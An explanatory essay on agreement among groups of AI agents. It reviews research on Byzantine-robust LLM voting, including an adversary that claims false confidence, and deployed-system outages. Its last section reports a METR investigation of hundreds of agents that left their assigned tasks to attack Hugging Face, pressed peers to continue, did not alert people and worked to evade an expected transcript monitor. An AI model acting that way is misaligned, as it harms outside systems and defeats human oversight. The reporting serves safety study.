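Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, report success with six of seven agents faulty, far beyond the classical limit of less than a third. Their method weights answers by confidence:

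1. Each agent answers a question and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. An agent that hears a more confident answer from a neighbour adopts it.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, not the one with the most votes.

In one example, six of seven agents answer 18 to a maths problem, each with a confidence of 0.005. The seventh gives the correct answer, 6, with a confidence of 0.656, and the group settles on 6.

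Zheng and colleagues measured a model's confidence in its answer either by asking the model or by using a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether the answer is right. With the classifier, and with every agent connected to every other, the share of correct answers on ten maths problems rose from 14% to 100%. The models' own statements of confidence were less useful, raising the share only from 26% to 30% on ten questions that tested judgements about safety.

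The six faulty agents in these tests were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo grouped with GPT-4o-mini. Unlike a traitor, they followed the protocol, reported their confidence honestly, and changed their answers when another agent gave a better one. The final score of 100% includes their answers. Zheng and colleagues had also picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong.

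Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when one agent lies about its confidence. Their groups had six honest agents and one adversary that gave poor answers and claimed a confidence of 1. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, a fully connected group's accuracy fell from 62% to zero once the agents applied the confidence rule. One liar among seven is well within the classical limit, so the rule did worse here than protocols from the 1980s would have.

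Lee and colleagues instead have each agent use its own model to score its own answer and every answer it receives. The agent discards up to F answers that score lower than its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it has to tolerate, and then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. Because the receiver scores the answers, an adversary can no longer increase its influence by claiming to be certain.

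They tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, on problems from another maths competition. Four honest copies faced three adversaries, so 43% of the group was faulty. The majority of the honest copies ended with the right answer on 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under the confidence rule, so the method limited the damage from talking to adversaries. But each honest copy had solved every problem before it heard from anyone else, so the copies would have done slightly better by not talking at all.

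Both methods drop an assumption behind the 3f + 1 bound, so neither disproves it. The proof assumes that members can't tell from a message's contents whether it is true. With a maths problem, every agent has all the evidence, so an honest agent can find or check the answer itself and ignore even a large majority of liars. The bank's copies can't check each other's votes this way, because each has examined different records. Zheng and colleagues also assume that faulty agents report their confidence honestly, which the theorem doesn't assume.

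How well an agent judges the answers it receives also depends on its own ability. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and keep its own wrong one. If the agents are copies of one model, they may all accept the same wrong answer.

Their work also covers which agents should be able to contact each other. If each agent ignores up to F neighbours, a sparse network can split into groups that no longer listen to one another. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues use networks with a property called (F + 1)-robustness. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group, so the agent still hears from at least one outsider after ignoring F neighbours. This ensures that information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, but whether the information is correct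 depends on the agents' scores. A network can have this property without connecting every pair of agents, so the agents can send fewer messages.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a scheme called DecentLLMs that also tolerates more than a third of its agents being faulty. It has no leader, which avoids the delays that a series of bad leaders can cause, and it compares all answers instead of accepting the first one that enough members approve. "Worker" agents answer a question at the same time, and "evaluator" agents score each answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. Ordinary software then shares the scores and combines them with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of extreme scores can move this point much less than an average.

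DecentLLMs stays within the classical limits because it relies on signatures, a known limit on delays and an honest majority. Under these conditions, the bank could tolerate 499 faulty copies out of 1,000. In a test that covered only one question, Jo and Park started with eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones that gave a bad answer full marks and all others zero. The group chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest evaluators, but chose the bad one with seven. Honest evaluators were still the majority, but their scores varied, while the dishonest evaluators all gave identical scores.

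On 100 questions from a difficult benchmark, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated 64 correct answers for a protocol in which two thirds must accept a leader's proposal and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Both estimates assume that the leader proposes the worst answer that could still win enough votes, so the comparison favours DecentLLMs. Even without an adversary, the evaluators ranked some wrong answers above correct ones in the example that Jo and Park describe in detail.

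### Larger groups and newer models

Agreement becomes harder when agents can't all talk to each other. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents that could message only their neighbours. There were no faults, and the agents had enough rounds for information to cross the whole network.

In the consensus task, all agents had to end with the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, and Llama 4 Scout 67% of the time. But the decision didn't have to reflect any input, so copies that always chose 0 would have passed without reading a message. The models differed more when the agents had to choose exactly one leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, while Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 19% of the time, even though every agent had a unique name and the group could have picked the first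 alphabetically.

Grötschla and colleagues also tested networks of up to 100 agents, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. In these two tasks and three others, the success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero at 100 agents. Part of the decline may come from strict scoring, since one wrong agent makes the whole group fail. If each agent independently had a 5% chance of giving a wrong final answer, a group of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a group of 100 only 0.6%.

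Transcripts of the smaller groups show other causes of failure. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents chose a strategy privately and never told their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistaken claims about the network.

Newer models do better at some of this. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) put 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. Each agent was told it would receive 20 pence if everyone chose its preferred colour, 15 pence if everyone chose the other, and nothing if they failed to agree. Each agent could see only its neighbours' choices. In some games it could also send messages, either to its neighbours or to everyone.

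Six open models, the largest released in 2024, agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (7.6%). People in similar experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time, depending on the conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 games (72%), although it never had the option of messaging everyone. It gave up its preferred colour more readily when most of its neighbours had chosen the other colour.

Following the majority didn't lead to agreement in every network. When Jones and colleagues divided the agents into nine tight groups of four with few links between them and allowed no messages, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all 30 games. Across the other five arrangements, it succeeded in 86% of games. Four agents that see mostly each other probably settle on one colour quickly. Each then sees a majority for that colour among its neighbours and has no reason to change, even if another group has settled on the other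 colour.

The agents in that game had preferences but no facts to share. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested groups in which each member held part of the evidence, as the bank's copies do. In one task, four agents had to estimate how many workers a business would need in each of three roles, and each knew one fact that the others didn't. In a harder task, six agents held facts that overlapped. For example, two agents had the same contract described in different units, and another knew that a contract reported by a colleague had been cancelled. The agents exchanged estimates for ten rounds. Gao counted a run as successful if the group's median was within one worker of the correct answer for every role and the members' estimates were at most one worker apart.

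The table shows the number of successful runs out of 40 for six models from 2026 when agents explained their estimates to each other.

| Model | Combining separate facts | Reconciling overlapping facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 5 |

Explanations accounted for most of the difference. On the easier task, agents succeeded in 8 of 240 runs when they exchanged only their estimates, compared with 220 when they also gave reasons. This suggests that the bank's copies should report what they have found, such as a corrupted file, and not just send "start" or "cancel".

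The low scores on the harder task don't mean that the GPT-5.6 models can't reach agreement, because Gao told the agents only that the median of their estimates would count, never asked them to agree, and set all models to a low level of reasoning. In 72 of the 240 runs with explanations, the median was right although the members disagreed. A system that needs only one number could use the median, but the disagreement matters if each member acts on its own estimate, as the bank's copies would.

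Gao also restarted, removed or added members during the easier task. The tests show that the remaining members can often use what a departed one has told them. When a member left without notice after explaining its estimates, the group still succeeded in 41 of 48 runs. The tests are too small to rank the models, because each combination of model, condition and problem was run only once.

### Improvised and programmed agreement

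In most of these experiments, the agents had to invent a procedure while using it. The results are therefore most relevant to agents that have to coordinate without a plan, and much less relevant to systems in which models only cast votes and ordinary software runs a protocol such as Paxos or PBFT. The filter of Anand and Pappas and the scoring system of Jo and Park are steps toward such a system, since both use code for part of the task.

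The adversaries were also much weaker than those in the proofs. Most were language models with a short instruction to cause trouble, or programs that repeated bad answers, and they didn't search for the weakest point in the group's procedure.

Nearly all the experiments used networks that delivered every message on time, so they didn't test the conditions behind the two generals problem or the FLP theorem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an exception, in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Groups without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks. Groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%, because the information had no other path to reach them. About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign. The study measured completed tasks, not agreement, but the result fits the earlier point that a network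 needs several independent paths to withstand faulty members.

Language models can also help to write the software they use to reach agreement, though this is harder than using an existing protocol. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) first gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol the code of an existing protocol and asked it to make it faster. The agent revised the code over 20 rounds. The versions from rounds 3 to 14 could stop serving requests even when a majority of the machines still worked. The best version was only slightly faster than the original.

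Burgelin and colleagues then built a more specialised system that gave the agent a library of published techniques, ready-made parts for the program, and tools for writing proofs that a computer can check. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, the agent designed and built a new protocol for machines that may crash. The protocol's average response time was 12% shorter than the fastest alternative's when half the requests changed data, and 33% shorter when few did.

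The agent also produced a machine-checked proof that the design is safe. The proof covers a mathematical model of the protocol, not the finished program, and it doesn't cover liveness. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that such work still needs human experts to guide the agent and check the result. They also used the system to verify published designs and found four previously unreported safety flaws.

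## Failures and successes of agreement in deployed systems

An incident report can show that a failure happens outside the laboratory and how it unfolds, but seldom how often it happens, because operators write about failures and not about the thousands of times the same protocol chose a leader without trouble. Many faults are never reported. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a set of slides on rare hardware failures, estimates that 90% are transient, so nobody sends the failed unit back to its manufacturer. He adds that repair staff see the most failures but know only the symptoms, and that most engineers who could describe a once-in-a-lifetime fault don't think it's worth a paper.

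Personal experience is too limited to show that a failure is rare enough for a safety-critical system. Driscoll estimates that a designer halfway through a 40-year career has spent less than 5,000 hours working hands-on with real systems. The fleet of a popular airliner flies more than that every few days. Someone who has never seen a certain failure in 5,000 hours can be 95% confident only that it happens less than once in about 1,700 hours, while safety-critical systems typically must fail less than once in 10 million to a billion hours.

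### A cracked diode

On 13 May 2008, while NASA was fuelling a space shuttle for mission STS-124, the shuttle's four control computers stopped agreeing. One computer disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one disagreed with the remaining two, and those two began to disagree with each other while engineers were looking for the cause.

All four computers and the connections between them were working. Driscoll traces the failure to a box that sent data to all four over a shared cable. A diode in the box had cracked, which made it behave like a capacitor, a part that stores charge, so the signal built up gradually at the start of each message. Some computers could detect the first bits and others couldn't, depending on small differences in their circuits and in the cable. The box sent 25 of these messages a second.

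In the terms of the generals' problem, a crack made the box behave like a traitorous commander who gives his lieutenants different orders. The shuttle had enough computers to cope with this, since the box and the four computers make five members and tolerating one traitor takes only four. But the computers also needed the second stage of Lamport's algorithm, in which the lieutenants compare their orders. Driscoll argues that no amount of redundancy is enough without protection against Byzantine faults, because one faulty part can split the computers into as many factions as there are computers. He also distrusts systems in which the majority shuts out a member that disagrees, since a faulty sender can cause healthy computers to be removed.

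The shuttle's computers had also split this way in a laboratory, more than 25 years before Driscoll's talk. A technician had fitted the wrong resistor at the end of a data cable, so signals bounced back and formed a standing wave. Two of the four computers were connected where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, and they split two against two.

*Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (Driscoll, Hall and colleagues, 2003) had already described real cases, including a series of incidents that almost led to the grounding of a type of airliner. A later version of the work, *The real Byzantine Generals* (2004), concludes that cryptography is not a useful solution in real systems of this kind. Most solutions need a circuit that turns an ambiguous signal into a clear one before receivers can read it differently. A signature would let a computer detect that it had misread a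 message, but a computer that read the same message correctly would still accept it, and the two would disagree. Signatures do help with the bank's problem, because its attacker sends clear messages.

On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers failed to operate, and the aircraft stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, according to a summary of the official investigation posted to a system safety mailing list (*A real-world Byzantine failure*). *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem and argues that Lamport's solution would have avoided it. If the faulty member can be one of the three computers, that solution requires a fourth computer or signed messages.

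### Six minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had an outage on 2 November 2020 that began with a network switch. *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook) explains that the switch kept running but stopped forwarding some traffic. If it had failed completely, a second switch would have taken over.

The damaged link disrupted etcd, a program that keeps important data consistent across several servers. It uses Raft, a simplified relative of Paxos in which members elect a leader. Node 1 could no longer reliably reach the leader, node 3, but both could still reach node 2. So node 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. Raft accepts no changes during an election, so the cluster stayed read-only until the switch recovered by itself six minutes later.

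The cluster failed the way a protocol designed for partial synchrony should. While the network was unreliable, the cluster stopped accepting changes instead of accepting contradictory ones, and it could continue once messages arrived again. Yet Cloudflare's customers had trouble with its dashboard and API for 6 hours and 33 minutes. At the worst moments, a quarter of API requests failed and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than normal.

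Cloudflare spent most of that time repairing the effects of a false alarm. With etcd read-only, two groups of database servers couldn't report that their main servers were healthy, so other software treated those servers as failed and promoted replacements. No data was lost, but because of a defect, every promotion forced all the remaining copies of the database to rebuild. One of the databases checked users' logins and was too busy to run without copies, and its first copy wasn't rebuilt until 21:20 that evening. A consensus protocol can in theory survive any number of false suspicions, but at Cloudflare most of the disruption came from how other software responded to one. Cloudflare afterwards made the system slower to promote a replacement.

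Lianza and Snook first called the failure Byzantine because the members had conflicting views of the network. They later added that specialists considered it an omission fault, in which messages go missing but none are false. Driscoll defines a Byzantine fault as one that shows different symptoms to different observers, which arguably covers the switch. "Omission fault" is the more useful label for a designer, because a system can tolerate omissions without a Byzantine protocol and the extra members it requires.

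### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lost the connection between its main East Coast data centre and its network hub there during routine maintenance on 21 October 2018. Engineers restored the connection after 43 seconds, but the service remained degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to decide which server was the primary for each database, meaning the one that accepts changes. Copies of Orchestrator used Raft to agree on the primary. During the 43 seconds, the copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast could still reach each other, so they formed a quorum and gave the West Coast the primary role. The quorum and its decision were both correct, and Orchestrator behaved as configured.

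The quorum had agreed on which servers should be in charge, but not on the data. The East Coast servers had recorded a few seconds of changes that never reached the West Coast, including 954 in one of the busiest groups of databases. When the link returned, GitHub's applications began sending new changes to the West Coast servers, which had accepted nearly 40 minutes' worth by the time engineers understood the situation. Each coast now had changes that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

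The engineers then had to make the CAP theorem's choice themselves, and they chose correct data over availability. They paused some services, restored databases from backups and copied the new changes back east. All primaries were back on the East Coast after about 12 hours, but dozens of copies used for reading were still hours behind, so users could see old data on one page and new data on the next. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although it was still reconciling the stranded changes by hand more than a week later. It also dropped about 200,000 automatic notifications to other services because they had waited too long in the queue.

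GitHub could have avoided the conflict by confirming a change only after the other coast had recorded it, but every change would then have had to wait for a message to cross the country and return. Instead, it stopped Orchestrator from moving the primary role between regions. If the East Coast becomes unreachable again, GitHub will have to wait or let people decide whether to move the role.

Waiting would have been much better in this case, since the link was back in under a minute, but nobody could have known that after ten seconds. A rule that always waits avoids the harm of replacing the primary just before the link returns, but it prolongs the outage when a data centre has burned down. The system's designers had to choose how many seconds to wait because, as in the FLP theorem, silence doesn't reveal whether a machine has failed or its messages are only delayed.

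### What usually works

The blog post *Analyzing the GitHub outage* quotes an argument that guaranteeing consistency reduces availability very little in practice. A consistent system has to stop answering only during a partition, and partitions become rarer as networks gain spare connections. The post presents GitHub's outage as a warning against relying on this argument.

A service that has one 43-second partition a year and refuses all requests until the partition ends is still available more than 99.9998% of the time, so staying consistent requires very little downtime. GitHub's actual outage lasted about 0.28% of a year, roughly 2,000 times as long, though much of the site kept working. As at Cloudflare, most of the damage came from a hurried response to the partition rather than the partition itself. Google's Spanner database also gives up availability during a partition to stay consistent,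 and this design works well if partitions are rare and the system can resume cleanly afterwards.

In both outages, the systems built around Raft relied on it for more than it guaranteed or reacted badly when it paused. Neither outage shows Raft letting two members decide differently. Similarly, the bank could vote correctly on moving its accounts and still lose a day because a payment program treats a slow vote as a crash. Two outages don't establish how reliable consensus protocols are in general, but they suggest that designers should look for trouble in how the surrounding systems use the protocol.

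Lianza and Snook write that most general-purpose systems don't protect against Byzantine faults, because protocols such as Paxos and Raft are faster and easier to understand. They think a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers may implement wrongly. Byzantine protocols were first used in aircraft and spacecraft, where they are closely tied to the control software. Newer designs are mostly for groups whose members don't trust each other. The bank is closer to that situation once copy 803 has read the planted instruction.

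Some engineers avoid the problem by making faulty members stop. Driscoll recommends self-checking pairs, citing the Boeing 777 as an example. Two processors do the same work, and the pair switches itself off if they disagree. A fault that would have misled the other members in different ways then looks to them like a crash, which is much easier to tolerate. The method fails if both processors make the same mistake, so two copies of one language model would be a poor pair for judging the accounts. It might still work for two machines running the vote-counting software.

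### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Some found a place to leave messages for one another, and others soon discovered it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

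The case is unusually relevant to the coordination of copies because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had given the agents a protocol or appointed a leader. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents did.

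Most of what the agents did on the board required no consensus. The table shows how an automatic classifier sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Only about 5% counted as coordination, although some requests may also have served as assignments. The agents could add findings to a shared list without coordinating, because a list that only grows is monotonic in the sense of the CALM theorem.

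The board also made equivocation difficult, since everyone saw the same text of each post. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or change messages, but found no case in which they succeeded. The shared server removed much of the need for agreement among the agents, but it also made them dependent on the server. Heavy traffic from agents had already caused an outage of the same service on 4 July, before this board existed.

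### Dividing the work

The agents divided their work without an election. The founder of the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a second agent with the same task arrived and took a similar name, which the investigators give as PHASEONE[big]. The second agent had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. Two copies with the same task are a standard example of symmetry, and here the difference in their budgets broke the symmetry.

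PHASEONE[big] became one of the main coordinators. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents became coordinators during the attack, and many joined a line of work, or "lane", that was already under way.

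None of these coordinators had authority over the others, and the system didn't need exactly one coordinator. If two of them assigned the same search, the agents wasted some effort, and PHASEONE[big] complained about duplicates. Preventing all duplication would have required something closer to consensus.

Being copies seems to have helped. Agents often understood extremely short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they shared a model and had similar tasks. They also had the same ideas independently. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent, 23619E, apparently invented mailboxes again. Minutes afterwards it tried to leave a message in the mailbox of 23619B, an agent with the same task, but 23619B hadn't created one, so being a copy didn't let 23619E know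 whether 23619B had had the idea yet.

The agents also made sacrifices for one another, and some ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs. A small fraction stayed focused on their own tasks, but the investigators noticed none of these urging others to do the shared work. This fits Shulman's expectation that copies would solve collective action problems, but training may explain it as well as identity does, since a researcher at OpenAI noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. Their willingness also had limits. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

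### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents had to agree when several of them could change the same thing, and they developed words for doing so. An "owner" was the agent in charge of a shared file or machine, "HOLD" was a request that others not touch it, and "VETO" was an objection to a plan.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another agent, D, had its own copy but hesitated to restore it, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D couldn't tell whether B had stopped or was only busy, which is the uncertainty at the centre of the FLP theorem. D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and said it would not write to the file for now.

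The countdown resembles a lease expiring, but B had never agreed to stop writing when the countdown ended. If B had resumed work at the wrong moment, both could have changed the file. The arrangement worked because B checked the board and accepted what it found.

Another agent announced a plan with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, then waited only about 40 seconds. No one did, but agents busy with long tasks could easily have missed the message, so their silence did not mean they had agreed.

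Sometimes agents ignored a hold or never saw it. One agent posted a hold, then discovered that somebody had changed a shared code repository anyway and that a job was about to run the wrong version. It planned to revert the change and post a veto. Meiklejohn's two coding agents collided similarly when both chose number 267 for a file. A shared repository lets all agents see the same code, but it doesn't determine whose version should be there. Rejecting every change based on an outdated version partly solves this problem, while a "HOLD" message works only if everyone reads and obeys it.

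The agents also had to deal with members that stopped responding. One announced a risky experiment on its own machine and promised to report the result. When no report came, the others declared the loss permanent within about ten minutes and warned everyone not to repeat the test. Their only evidence was the missing report, but they were right, as the agent's transcript ends just after the experiment.

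Other machines reset without warning and returned their agents' memories to an earlier state. Agents began saving notes on the board, which survived these resets. Paxos members likewise save their promises where they will survive a restart. One agent also set up a program that posted at regular intervals, so that the others could infer a reset from a missing post. This is the usual way to build a failure detector, and the agents arrived at it after several days of guessing. Earlier, one agent had predicted a wave of resets from very little evidence and called on a team to prepare, but the predicted resets did not happen.

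### Signed messages

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On 13 July, an agent confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. A different agent worried that someone might impersonate an agent on purpose. In response, the agents adopted digital signatures. To sign its messages, an agent first posted a public key with its name.

At least 19 agents had posted keys by the end of that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. They used signatures mainly for important instructions, such as permission to go ahead. The scheme could prove that later messages came from whoever first claimed a name, but not that the claimant was entitled to it, because the agents had no trusted list of keys from before they met. Checking signatures was up to each agent, and at least one acted on a signed message without verifying it.

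### The agents that stayed out

About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, but few of them seem to have decided against it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them took part, so at most 53 stayed out. Most of the other agents that didn't join had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it had faded.

The agents never voted on whether to attack. Once one agent had found a way in and others had confirmed it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Nearly all joined to get information about how their own tasks would be scored, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The agents had similar goals, ran mostly on the same model and read the same news, so they made similar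 choices. They could coordinate without consensus because the attack didn't require everyone to join or to start at the same moment.

For the same reason, an agent that refused couldn't stop the rest. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but the others carried on. Another recognised that the attack was outside its task and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did.

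A single objection did stop a plan when an agent asked for objections. The agent was considering writing to a dataset's owner to request access but was unsure whether this was acceptable, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first agent obeyed. The bank's rule that any "cancel" vote stops the move gives each copy a similar power, but that rule binds everyone, while a veto on the board had force only if the agent that received it chose to respect it.

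Having hundreds of members didn't protect the group from failures with a common cause. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them. Activity fell sharply, and the remaining agents didn't restore it to its former level before Hugging Face locked them out the next day.

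The agents also shared a mistake. They had concluded from a research paper about the test that a program would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI had set up no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days working on ways around the check they expected, assigning tasks, correcting one another's work and risking their own runs for the group.
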